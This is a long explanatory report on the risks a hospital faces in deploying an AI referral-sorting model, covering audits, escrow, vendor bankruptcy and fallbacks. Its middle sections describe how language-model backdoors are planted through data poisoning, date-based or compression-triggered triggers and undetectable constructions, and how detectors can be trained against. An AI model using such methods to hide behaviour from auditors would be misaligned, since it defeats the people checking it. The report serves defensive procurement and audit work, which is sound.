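Most assessments of AI models are voluntary. In July 2026, Illinois enacted SB 315, the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law takes effect at the start of 2027 and the audits begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but they don't require the same annual audit. None of these laws would require the volunteer who compressed the hospital's model to hire an auditor.

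Developers who sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to obtain independent evaluations of their riskiest models if they can find qualified assessors. Signing gives them a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Brundage and colleagues noted in January 2026 that Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed.

The Act's conformity assessments apply to high-risk systems, not to general-purpose models on their own. Its list of high-risk uses includes emergency patient triage, which might cover the hospital's system, depending on how staff use it. Amendments that EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 move the compliance date for systems with these listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already need outside approval under other EU laws, such as many medical devices, the amendments move the date from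 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

For most uses on the Act's list, including triage, the provider carries out its own conformity assessment. An outside assessor, called a notified body, takes part if the system is also a medical device and the rules for medical devices require one. A hospital that builds a system and puts it into service under its own name can count as the provider. It could then be responsible for checking its own work, including whether it has suitable protection against poisoned training data and tampered pre-trained components.

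The Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Replacing the model with a different compressed copy might qualify. The hospital can decide this more easily if its assessment file records the hash of the model it tested and the updates it expected to make.

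## Backdoors that pass both signature checks and tests

The hospital could verify every signature, repeat the compression itself and hire an assessor to test the exact file it loads, and still install a model with a backdoor. Every check passes if someone planted the backdoor before the developer signed the release and tied it to a trigger that the assessor's tests don't include.

### How a backdoor gets into a signed model

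A language model learns by adjusting its weights to predict text. If its training data repeatedly pairs an unusual phrase with a particular response, the model learns that pairing too. Its other answers barely change because other text rarely contains the phrase. Adding such pairs to the training data is called data poisoning.

The developer may not know about the backdoor. Much training data comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. Outside contractors often supply the data for fine-tuning, and Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, point out that an attacker could infiltrate these contractors. In these cases the developer signs the model in good faith. A dishonest developer or employee could also plant the backdoor deliberately, by choosing the training examples or editing the weights, and the signature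 would be just as valid.

### The experiment with 250 documents

Earlier research assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that would be an unrealistic amount of text. Souly and colleagues, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

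They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Larger models were trained on proportionally more clean text, up to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase, into each training set. A successfully poisoned model would produce gibberish after the trigger phrase and write normally otherwise.

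The attack worked at every model size tested with 250 documents but failed with 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

A model that quietly marks strokes as routine would be far more dangerous than one that produces gibberish, which is harmless and easy to notice. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour takes more poisoned documents. They also didn't test whether a backdoor from this early stage survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. They didn't try to get poisoned documents through a real developer's data filters.

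Their fine-tuning experiment comes closer to a harmful attack. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse dangerous requests unless the trigger was present. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The hospital should therefore worry at least as much about a company that fine-tunes the model on referrals as about the original developer, because fine-tuning datasets are smaller and often come from fewer people.

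### How little a clean test result proves

Suppose a trigger appears in one input per million. The chance that 100,000 random tests all miss it is

(1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

The tester would need about three million inputs for a 95% chance of hitting it once.

When n tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/n. A perfect score on 300 urgent referrals therefore couldn't rule out a 1% miss rate. After 100,000 clean tests, the bound is 3 in 100,000. At that rate, a hospital could still expect one or two failures in a year of 50,000 referrals.

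Even this bound holds only for inputs like those in the test, and an attacker can choose a trigger that is nothing like them. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases, so random testing has almost no chance of finding the one the attacker chose.

A trigger can also be absent during testing and common afterwards. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built models that behave normally when the prompt includes "the year is 2026" and misbehave when it includes "the year is 2027". If the hospital's wrapper added the current year to each referral in this wording, a test in December 2026 would find nothing, and every referral could set off the backdoor from 1 January 2027. Testers can vary the date if they think of it, but they can't anticipate every possible trigger.

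### What "undetectable" means in theory

In some cases, better scanners provably cannot solve the problem. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company keeps a secret key that lets it slightly alter any application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it.

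Let h be a model from honest training and h* a backdoored one. Let D be any scanner that outputs 1 when it considers a model suspicious. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient D,

|Pr[D(h) = 1] − Pr[D(h*) = 1]| is negligible

A scanner is "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A negligible difference is one too small for any efficient scanner to exploit.

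The result has two versions. In the black-box version, the scanner can only send the model inputs and read its answers. The attacker adds a hidden component that changes the answer if the fine details of the input contain a valid digital signature. Without the private key, finding even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ would require forging a signature. This works for any classifier if the signature scheme is secure, though someone who could read the weights might notice the extra component.

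In the white-box version, the scanner has access to everything, including the weights and the training data. The attacker trains honestly on the right data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that such a backdoor can go undetected in two simple kinds of model, one of them a network with a single hidden layer. The proofs assume that no efficient algorithm can solve certain problems about lattices and hidden patterns in random data.

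*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) later extended the white-box result to more realistic models, specifically standard pre-trained image classifiers. But its proof compares the backdoored model with a copy of the original that has random noise added to its weights. Accuracy fell by roughly 1.5 to 8 percentage points, which a customer who knew the original's scores might notice.

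Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) went further in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, showing that for a class of deep networks, even a scanner with unlimited computing power could do little better than guess whether a backdoor is present. The result requires the first layer to be a fixed random matrix and the later layers to meet other conditions. They also found that one of the 2022 constructions gave the attacker little advantage, because someone without the key could manipulate the model even more effectively. A construction for language models exists, but they consider it far from practical.

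So no one has shown a practical, provably undetectable backdoor in the kind of model the hospital runs. But the theory does rule out a scanner that works on every possible model, so a vendor who promises one is overpromising.

All these constructions need an attacker who controls the training or the weights. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that an outsider who can only poison data has less power. A poisoned model has to use labelled examples to learn the rule that separates triggers from ordinary inputs, so a defender with equally many examples could learn the rule by running the same training. Experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this.

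The argument is useful mostly after an attack, because it depends on the defender already having a good sample of inputs that trigger the backdoor. A hospital choosing a model has no such inputs.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares methods that remove a backdoor whether or not anyone can detect it to washing hands without checking for germs first.

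The simplest example is a program P that adds and subtracts numbers from 0 to 99, keeping only the last two digits, and gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. To add 20 and 30 safely, a user picks a random number, say 57, and uses P to compute 20 + 57, which is 77, and 30 − 57, which wraps around to 73. The user then runs P on 77 + 73, which gives 50. An attacker who had corrupted only "20 + 30" would fail, because P never receives that input. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

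The trick works because addition lets a user rebuild one answer from the answers to random questions. Goldwasser and colleagues proved similar results for cases where the correct answers nearly follow certain mathematical forms, such as a linear function or a polynomial. Nobody knows how to split a stroke referral into random referrals whose urgency ratings add up to the correct rating.

More training is the usual practical remedy, but it is unreliable. The signature-based backdoors of 2022 can survive it, and Choudhary and colleagues found that fine-tuning weakened theirs in some settings but not others. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites earlier work in which Anthropic's safety training failed to remove planted behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a newer technique, targeted latent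 adversarial training, improved removal without knowledge of the trigger. The hospital would still struggle to confirm that any of these methods had worked, since a model whose backdoor survived would pass the same tests as a clean one.

### What current detectors find

Ordinary backdoors leave traces that several detectors look for. Microsoft's scanner relies on the fact that poisoned models tend to memorise their poisoned examples. Given only the formatting markers from its chat template, such a model may output fragments of those examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects the fragments, extracts likely phrases and scores each one by how strongly it takes over the model's attention and narrows its range of answers. The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because a partial one often activates the backdoor.

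Other methods subtract a trusted base model from a fine-tuned one and examine the change in the weights. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, measures how strongly the change acts on each token in the vocabulary, then compares that with harmless fine-tunes:

z = (token's score − average score in clean fine-tunes) ÷ standard deviation

For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", "ledger" had the highest z of 49,152 tokens. The comparison is essential because the raw rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes already had a correlation of 0.78.

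In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) gives a language model a one-page summary of the change and a short description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do. The language model flags security-relevant changes that the description doesn't cover. This method would suit the hospital because it knows what it ordered.

*Lazare, veni foras* (2026) tested two ways of auditing models in which someone had directly edited a few neurons. In the first, Claude Opus 5.5 audited each model and could inspect its weights and run it. In the second, an automatic detector used features based on what the AI auditors had looked for.

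*Watch the Weights* (2025) instead monitors a model in use. It records how ordinary prompts interact with the main changes from fine-tuning and flags any prompt whose interaction falls outside the normal range.

| Method | Access needed | Backdoors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Weights | 36 of 41 models | 0 of 13 |
| Khilar's weight statistic | Weights, trusted base model and several clean fine-tunes | A trigger token in 14 of 14 models | 0 of 6, in a separate test |
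| Bulut's one-page summary | Weights, trusted base model and clean fine-tunes | 40 of 47 models | 7 of 320 |
| Audit by Claude Opus 5.5 | Weights, and permission to run the model | 64 of 114 models | 2 of 103 |
| Automatic detector in *Lazare, veni foras* | Weights | 32 of 35 models | 3 of 31 |
| *Watch the Weights* | Weights and base model, during use | 93% to 100% of triggered prompts | Under 1% of ordinary prompts |

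The rates aren't directly comparable, because each study planted its own backdoors. Some samples are also very small. With no false alarms in 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%. The figures for Microsoft's scanner come from *Compositional Threat Analysis* and cover backdoors with a fixed response. The company says variable responses are harder to reconstruct. Khilar cites a wider range for *Watch the Weights*, 56% to 100%.

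Bulut's method caught none of 48 backdoored adapters, and none of 12 models that changed a single character in a web address. Its main test used a model with only 270 million parameters. The same reviewer did better when it read a comparison of how the base and fine-tuned models ran on six example tasks, catching 46 of 47 full fine-tunes and 41 of 48 adapters. Bulut says that reading the weights hasn't been shown to work better than running the model.

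An attacker who knows the detector can also train against it. Khilar did this by penalising the model during training for showing the telltale pattern. The statistic then recovered no triggers, while the backdoor worked every time and accuracy on normal prompts didn't change.

Harmless changes can look suspicious too. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found anomalies in the weights after benign fine-tuning and concluded that such anomalies don't establish malicious intent. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, found that many detectors are extremely sensitive to ordinary training choices such as the learning rate.

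Signing helps with the methods that need a trusted base model. If a software company fine-tuned the hospital's model, the hospital can verify the developer's original model and subtract it. But if the developer planted the backdoor, both models contain it and it won't show up in the difference.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) relaxes this requirement by using any clean public model, even one from another family. The method trains the clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then looks for prompts where the two still differ. It ranked prompts related to the hidden behaviour well above chance. However, the test set included a few groups of related prompts by design, and a real auditor might not have any.

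Hughes and colleagues gave the defender the model's weights and a known concern, such as that the model might stop refusing harmful requests, but no clean model. Across roughly 800 backdoored models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, automated searches never recovered the trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards without any backdoor. Testing candidate triggers one by one worked wherever the backdoor was effective, but the researchers had included the real trigger in their list of about 24,000 candidates. A real defender wouldn't know whether the trigger was on the list, and testing every candidate with about 150 prompts takes some 3.6 million runs.

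Interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, have had mixed results. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used them to distinguish prompts containing a backdoor trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but the researchers already knew the triggers. *AuditBench* (2026) gave an AI investigator 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as secret political loyalties. The investigator did best with tools that only questioned the model, and its success varied greatly with how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the model.

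A site that scanned every upload would also get mostly false alarms. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a detector has Bulut's rates of 85% and 2.2%. Among 100,000 models, it would flag 85 of the 100 backdoored ones and about 2,200 clean ones, so only about one alarm in 27 would be real. The hospital has just one model to investigate, so a false alarm would create much less work for it. During use, a false-alarm rate just under 1% would send about two referrals per working day to a person for checking, which is a reasonable amount of work for catching a trigger when it appears.

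### Models that misbehave only after compression

The hospital's assessor also has to test the right version. Quantization rounds each weight, so different originals can produce the same compressed model. If only whole numbers were allowed, 2.6 and 3.4 would both become 3. Egashira and colleagues used this to build weights that become harmful only after compression. Their attack worked on three models and nine GGUF compression types.

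The developer's signature would be valid, tests of the 16-bit release would find nothing, and even an audit at a high Assurance Level could miss the backdoor if it covered only that release. Compressing the model in-house wouldn't help either. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) calls the mismatch between the tested and deployed versions the validation–deployment gap.

The hospital should test the exact 4-bit file that its server loads, because another compressed version may behave differently. *Watch your steps* (2025) studied a small Llama model with a hidden tendency to insert advertisements, which appeared at 4 bits but not at 8. The hospital should also run the same referrals through the 16-bit original and read the ones where the results differ. Compression always causes a few differences, but if most of them change "urgent" to "routine", the hospital shouldn't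 use the file until someone has explained why.

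## Escrow of models and code against vendor failure

The hospital also has to plan for losing whoever maintains its model. A volunteer who uploaded a compressed model file has no obligation to the hospital, which can only keep its own copy. Escrow is for suppliers under contract. Suppose the hospital buys its referral sorter from a medical software vendor, which fine-tuned the open-weight model on old referrals, compressed it, wrote the wrapper code and fixes faults for an annual fee. Everything runs on the hospital's own server, so if the vendor goes bankrupt, the server will still sort referrals the next morning. But if doctors later adopt a new referral form or someone finds a security flaw in the wrapper, the hospital will not have the source code it needs to update the software.

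### How an escrow agreement works

Software escrow emerged in the 1980s, according to Ryan and Sweet's *Software Escrow* (2024). Ryan and Sweet work for an escrow firm, as do most people who write on the subject, so their claims about its benefits are partly advertising.

The vendor, the hospital and an escrow agent sign the agreement. The vendor uploads the agreed materials to the agent's storage and updates them either with each major release or daily, by automatic copying from its code repository. The agent checks the materials as thoroughly as the customer pays for.

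The agreement lists the events that allow a release. Escode's *What is Software Escrow?* (2026) gives the usual ones, including insolvency, the end of support, a serious breach that the vendor doesn't fix after notice, and failure to update the deposit. Codekeeper's *What is AI escrow?* suggests adding events specific to AI, such as a steep price rise or the withdrawal of a model version that the customer depends on. Vendors will probably resist releasing their source code over a price rise.

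When a release event occurs, the hospital asks the agent for the materials. The agent tells the vendor, allows it some time to object, and delivers the materials if it doesn't. If the vendor objects, the hospital and vendor follow the dispute procedure they agreed on, often arbitration.

The hospital may then use the materials to keep its own system running but may not sell them. The vendor or its successor still owns them. The agreement should also let the hospital share the materials with outside engineers, since it probably doesn't employ anyone who could maintain the code.

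Escode, an escrow provider, quotes £750 to £1,250 to set up an agreement, £1,400 to £1,850 a year to maintain it, and from £1,500 to over £15,000 to test the deposit. The customer usually pays the annual fee so that the protection doesn't lapse if the vendor runs short of money.

### What an AI deposit has to contain

Traditional source-code escrow covers the program and the instructions for building it. For the referral sorter, that is only one row of this table:

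| Material | Why the hospital needs it |
|---|---|
| Weights, both the fine-tuned 16-bit version and the 4-bit file | The 4-bit file runs the service; engineers need the 16-bit version to retrain or recompress it |
| Tokenizer, chat template and configuration | The model gives wrong or worse answers without the exact files |
| Serving code | The wrapper's source, the version of llama.cpp and the build settings |
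| Prompts | They include the definition of "urgent" |
| Fine-tuning data and scripts | Engineers need them to retrain the model, for example on a new referral form |
| Evaluation set | Labelled referrals, with the live system's scores, show whether a rebuilt model is as accurate as the old one |
| Licences | They set out what the hospital may do with the base model, libraries and data |
| Hardware specifications | The type of graphics card, its memory and its driver version |

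Ryan and Sweet treat an AI model as code plus the data behind it, and conclude that a deposit needs both. This leaves out the most important item, the trained weights. Someone with only the code and data would have to repeat the training, which is expensive and would produce different weights. Escode's list includes the weights but only the "schemas" of the training data, which describe how the data is organised. Nobody could retrain the model from those, although Escode claims that its AI deposits contain what is needed to rebuild a system from scratch.

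Evaluation sets are easy to forget. Codekeeper mentions them, but Escode's list omits them, and so does the list in *Is escrow necessary or relevant to AI?* (2026), an ITWeb article by the legal counsel of the escrow firm Escrowsure.

The fine-tuning data is harder to place in escrow because it consists of patients' referrals, perhaps from several hospitals. The vendor may have no right to pass other hospitals' records to an escrow agent, let alone to this hospital. The hospital can keep its own referrals and labels for retraining, but should assume that it won't get anyone else's.

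### Why an untested deposit is weak protection

Suppose that a working system needs 30 separate items, and that the vendor remembers to include each one with a probability of 98%. If the omissions are independent, the chance of a complete deposit is

0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55

Even a careful vendor would therefore leave something out of the escrow deposit nearly half the time, and the hospital would find out only after the vendor's engineers had left for other jobs.

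The cheapest test is an inventory check, in which the agent confirms that the listed files are present, undamaged and free of known malware. This check misses anything absent from the list, such as a library that the wrapper fetches from the vendor's private server. To find such omissions, the agent has to build the software on a clean machine with no connection to the vendor. In a full rebuild, the agent also starts the service and sends it test referrals.

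Codekeeper argues that file checks are less informative for AI than for ordinary software. A deposit might pass them and still fail because the weights are incomplete or the settings work on only one platform. In Codekeeper's most thorough test, engineers confirm that the model loads, the prompts execute and the workflows run. The hospital should also ask for an accuracy test, because a model with the wrong chat template could load and answer every referral but put many in the wrong category. The escrow agent can detect this by running the evaluation set and comparing the results with the live system's scores.

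Software Contract Negotiation, which advises software buyers, calls an unverified deposit "theatre" in its guide *Escrow and Source Code Access* and recommends a build test at least once a year.

Even a tested deposit goes out of date. If the vendor last updated it in March and fixed a fault with children's referrals in June, restoring from the deposit would bring the fault back. The hospital can easily check for this itself by comparing the hash of the model file on its server with the hash in the latest deposit's manifest. Daily copying keeps a deposit current, but it would also copy a malicious release within a day, so the agent should keep older versions too.

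### How long the hospital would need

The times below are illustrative. They assume that the agent successfully rebuilt the system within the past year:

| Step | Who does it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Request the release and wait for objections | The hospital's lawyers and the agent | Two weeks, or months if the vendor objects |
| Download the deposit and check its hashes | A hospital engineer | One day |
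| Build and start the service | A contractor who knows llama.cpp | Up to a week |
| Run the evaluation set and review the errors | The contractor and two radiologists | One week |

That comes to about a month, half of it spent waiting. ITWeb's article claims that delay, rather than a lack of technology, causes most failures to keep a service going. It offers no data, but the claim fits this case. If the deposit were untested, the contractor might spend months reconstructing what was missing and still fail.

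A month is tolerable here because the old system keeps running in the meantime. Software Contract Negotiation describes escrow as most useful when the customer already runs the software on its own machines, as it does here. If the vendor hosted the service instead, sorting would stop when its servers did, and the radiology department would need another way to sort referrals until the rebuilt system was ready. Few customers could take over a large hosted service.

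For hosted services, the guide recommends a contractual right to keep using the vendor's live system for 6 to 12 months during the move. This would help if the vendor discontinued a product, but a vendor with no money can't honour it.

### Builder.ai

Builder.ai, a British company that used AI and human programmers to build apps for other businesses, was once worth about $1.5 billion but ran out of money very suddenly. In May 2025, its chief executive said that the lender Viola Credit had seized $37 million from its accounts, leaving $5 million (Bloomberg Government, *Microsoft-Backed Builder.ai Set for Bankruptcy After Cash Seized*, 2025). In a filing dated 2 June, the company then entered Chapter 7 bankruptcy in the United States, the procedure for closing a company and selling what it owns (Bloomberg Law, *Builder.ai Files for Bankruptcy After Creditors Seize Accounts*, 2025).

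Some customers didn't have the code they had paid for. The National (2025) quotes a commenter on Builder.ai's LinkedIn page who asked what the company was doing to get customers the code for their completed apps. StartupTalky's *Builder.ai Bankruptcy* describes how an education start-up, a $65,000 client, was locked out of its product. It is unclear how many customers recovered their code. A customer with a tested copy in escrow could have hired another developer to take over.

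Copies of the vendor's cloud passwords, which Escode recommends for hosted services, would have been less useful. Builder.ai owed $85 million to Amazon and $30 million to Microsoft, according to The Stack. Both sell cloud computing, and a cloud provider can suspend a customer's account for non-payment. The hospital should therefore require a deposit that works on machines the vendor doesn't rent.

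The case also shows how a badly worded release event can fail. Two months after the US filing, BusinessCloud (2025) reported that Builder.ai had not appointed administrators in Britain. About 200 former employees couldn't claim government redundancy payments because the Insolvency Service needed a case number from formal proceedings. An escrow agreement that required the appointment of a British administrator before release would not have released the escrowed material either.

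An event that the hospital can prove by itself, such as the vendor leaving an urgent fault report unanswered for ten days, is safer. It also covers more cases and avoids a difficulty in US law, which restricts clauses that change a contract merely because one side has filed for bankruptcy. Software Contract Negotiation points out that takeovers and discontinued products are much more common than bankruptcies, and that traditional agreements usually don't cover them.

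*AI Assets in Bankruptcy*, by Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues, uses Builder.ai to illustrate a different risk, that a company's "AI" may consist largely of people. It cites allegations that Builder.ai's programmers did the work by hand. The founder, Sachin Dev Duggal, has denied that the company's system had little or no automation. A full rebuild would expose a vendor that relied on hidden manual work before it failed, because the escrow agent would be running the software without the vendor's staff.

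### What US bankruptcy law lets a customer keep

In a US bankruptcy, the trustee who manages the failed company's affairs can reject a contract if both sides still have duties under it. The company then stops performing, and the customer can claim damages but may never receive them in full. In 1985, an appeals court let a bankrupt company cancel a technology licence this way. Congress responded by adding section 365(n) to the Bankruptcy Code through *Public Law 100-506* (1988).

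If the trustee rejects a licence to intellectual property, section 365(n) lets the customer either treat the contract as over and claim damages, or keep its rights for the rest of the licence. If a customer that keeps its rights asks in writing for the licensed material, the trustee must hand over what it holds if the contract provides for that. The trustee also must not stop the customer from getting the material from "another entity", such as an escrow agent.

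The protection extends to any agreement "supplementary" to the licence. Cooley's *Protecting IP Rights From A Licensor's Bankruptcy* (2009) says this should include technology escrow. The hospital can strengthen its position if the licence and the escrow agreement refer to each other. Morgan Lewis (2015), another law firm, offers a sample clause in which both parties state that section 365(n) applies to the licence.

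If the hospital keeps the licence, it must continue to pay all royalties and can't deduct money that the vendor owes it. It gets no repairs, because the trustee doesn't have to perform the vendor's other duties. The contract should therefore set separate fees for the licence and maintenance, because with a single annual fee the hospital could end up paying for maintenance that nobody provides.

The customer keeps its rights only "as such rights existed" just before the bankruptcy began. FindLaw's *Bankruptcy Code Section 365(n) Protects Licensees Right to Continued Use* explains that these don't include rights in anything the vendor creates later. If a buyer takes over the vendor's code and improves the model, the hospital would need a new contract to get the improved version.

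The section's coverage of AI is also uncertain. Fish & Richardson point out that the law protects only certain kinds of intellectual property, mainly trade secrets, patents and copyrights. Secret weights fit fairly well as trade secrets, but copyright is more doubtful because a training run, not a person, produced them. A subscription to a hosted model may give the customer no licensed material to keep. Chafetz and colleagues note that there have been few AI bankruptcies, so courts have had little chance to settle these questions. If the hospital's vendor went bankrupt outside the United States, the outcome would depend on local law.

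### Character.AI

Some bankrupt vendors continue under a new owner. Character.AI, which runs chatbots that play fictional characters, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company told users that the service and paid subscriptions would continue for the time being and that users could export or delete their data. It also said it would shut the platform down if no suitable buyer appeared.

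The company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which offered over $32 million, as the winning bidder for the platform and its AI models. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, identifies the bidder's backer as the investment firm Octave Advisors. Disney won a separate licence to some of the technology, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million. The sales still needed court approval, with a hearing scheduled for 7 and 8 December and completion expected around the end of the month.

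Under this plan, adult users would keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. Accounts belonging to users under 18 would not transfer. Any user could export their own data beforehand, but the export did not include the model that had written the replies. For seven weeks, users had no assurance that the service would survive, and its survival depended on finding a buyer.

The buyer also acquires the data. In the Character.ai sale, state attorneys general said the data covered more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors, and 42 attorneys general tried to block the sale. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) found that the template contract for buyers transferred the assets "as is" and did not specify how a buyer must treat users' conversations. A hospital whose vendor stores referrals should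 settle how a buyer must treat them in its own contract, well before any sale.

Business customers also risk missing the deadline to object to such a sale. Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) states that the company was seeking to sell its assets free and clear of other parties' claims and interests. The company published the notice on 5 November and required objections to the sale by 18 November, with separate rules for objections about contracts. A customer that missed such a deadline might later have to argue in court that its licence had survived. The hospital should therefore assert its section 365(n) and escrow rights in writing as soon as its vendor files.

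Jones (2026) argued in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* that the court should pause the sale until it knew how the company had built its models, because the company may have had no legal right to some of the data. The same doubt can apply to model weights held in escrow. If a vendor trained a model on patient records without permission, a court could order it to stop using the model, and a customer with a copy might have to stop too.

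### Models that the vendor cannot deposit

A vendor can deposit only what it has the right to share, and bankruptcy doesn't expand those rights. Chafetz and colleagues describe two common situations. In one, the vendor has fine-tuned someone else's closed model, so it controls the changes but not the underlying model. In the other, it only sends requests to a hosted model such as ChatGPT, and owns little more than a right of access. In both cases, the vendor may be unable to transfer its contract without the model provider's consent.

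Escode suggests depositing the access keys for such a model. But the keys only open the vendor's account, which the model's developer can close if the vendor stops paying or the contract forbids sharing. With such a model, the deposited prompts would still be useful, but the hospital would need its own contract with the developer or a different model to test them on. The hospital's vendor actually started from an open-weight model, so the hospital can download the original, verify the developer's signature and store both before anything goes wrong.

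Developers of the most advanced closed models have strong reasons not to deposit their weights. The weights are very valuable, and each extra copy is another target for thieves. A single hospital has little bargaining power and probably couldn't afford the hardware to run such a model. An escrow agent could hold an encrypted copy while a second party held the key, which would reduce the risk of theft but not the cost of running the model. For these models, a second supplier is a more realistic safeguard than escrow.

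### Signing the deposit

Someone who breaks into the agent's storage could also alter the deposit. The hospital would then install the altered model when nobody was left at the vendor to confirm what the genuine files looked like.

Signing protects against this just as it does against a dishonest distributor. With each update, the vendor signs a manifest that covers the entire deposit and sends the manifest's hash to both the hospital and the agent. The agent includes that hash in its report whenever it tests the deposit. On release, the hospital checks the files against the manifest, and the manifest against the hash it has on record.

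The hospital shouldn't rely on the vendor's signature alone after an insolvency. The signing key might pass to the company's buyer or remain on a former employee's laptop, and whoever holds it could sign a new manifest that looks genuine. The hospital can guard against this by checking against the hash it recorded while the vendor was still in business. If it has lost that record, it can accept a manifest with an independent timestamp from before the failure.

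A signature doesn't keep the files secret, so the agent also has to encrypt them and store the key elsewhere.

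## Fallback models and suppliers

Rebuilding the referral sorter from escrow would take about a month, and some models can't go into escrow at all. The hospital therefore needs another way to decide which patients to scan first. It also needs one for more routine problems, such as when the server breaks down or an engineer finds that the model file doesn't match its manifest.

### Six kinds of fallback

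The options below are ordered roughly from a close replacement for the model to working without a model. The times and costs are rough estimates for the hospital and assume that staff have prepared each option beforehand.

| Fallback | Time to switch | Cost | What the hospital loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second model already running on another server | Seconds | Another server all year, and a full assessment of the second model | Little, though some referrals will end up in a different category |
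| Second hosted supplier | Minutes | Little until used, then a fee per referral | Privacy, because referrals leave the building, and control over which model answers |
| Stored open-weight model | Half a day | Storage, a spare server and regular tests | Sorting during that half day, and perhaps some accuracy |
| Earlier version of the main model | Up to an hour, if the hospital kept the file | Almost nothing | Every repair since that version |
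| Rule-based system | Minutes | A few days to write, plus upkeep | Most of the ability to understand prose |
| Staff sorting by hand | Up to an hour | Staff time | Speed, and the other work those staff would have done |

Preparing a fallback takes much longer than switching to it. A hosted supplier needs a contract, working access keys and permission to receive patients' details, and arranging these during an outage could take months. The switch can be automatic. Vercel's *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway* describes a service that passes requests on to many models. The customer lists models in order, and if the first refuses a request, the service tries the others in turn.

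Hardware is less of an obstacle to storing a good model than it used to be. Patience (2026) reports in *Patience on AI* that an open-weight Meta model with 816 billion parameters runs on two Mac Studio desktop computers. But the hospital would have to run and secure a stored model itself. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* warns that a self-run model may also come without a supplier's promise to cover legal claims over harmful or inaccurate answers, and that its licence may restrict commercial use.

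The hospital can keep an earlier version of a local model indefinitely, but a supplier can withdraw a hosted one. On 31 July 2026, GitHub (2026) told users of its programming assistant, Copilot, that it would retire several older Claude models on 1 September. A customer who had planned to fall back on one of them had a month to find a replacement.

A rule-based system might mark a referral as urgent if it contains "sudden", "weak arm" or another phrase from a list. It would wrongly flag "no sudden headache" and miss "left arm gone floppy". The hospital can make the second mistake much less dangerous by having a person read every referral that matches no phrase, instead of marking it routine.

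Sorting referrals by hand is a fairly practical fallback here. At 50,000 referrals a year, the department receives about 200 per working day. If each takes two minutes to read and sort, that is under seven hours of work, or roughly one person's day. Many organisations couldn't replace their AI so easily, because they use it for work they never had enough people to do.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

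In June 2026, Anthropic's customers lost a model overnight even though the company was solvent and its servers worked. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, a hosted model for general use, on 9 June. It released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of security partners.

At 5:21pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a US export-control order that barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone but kept its other models running.

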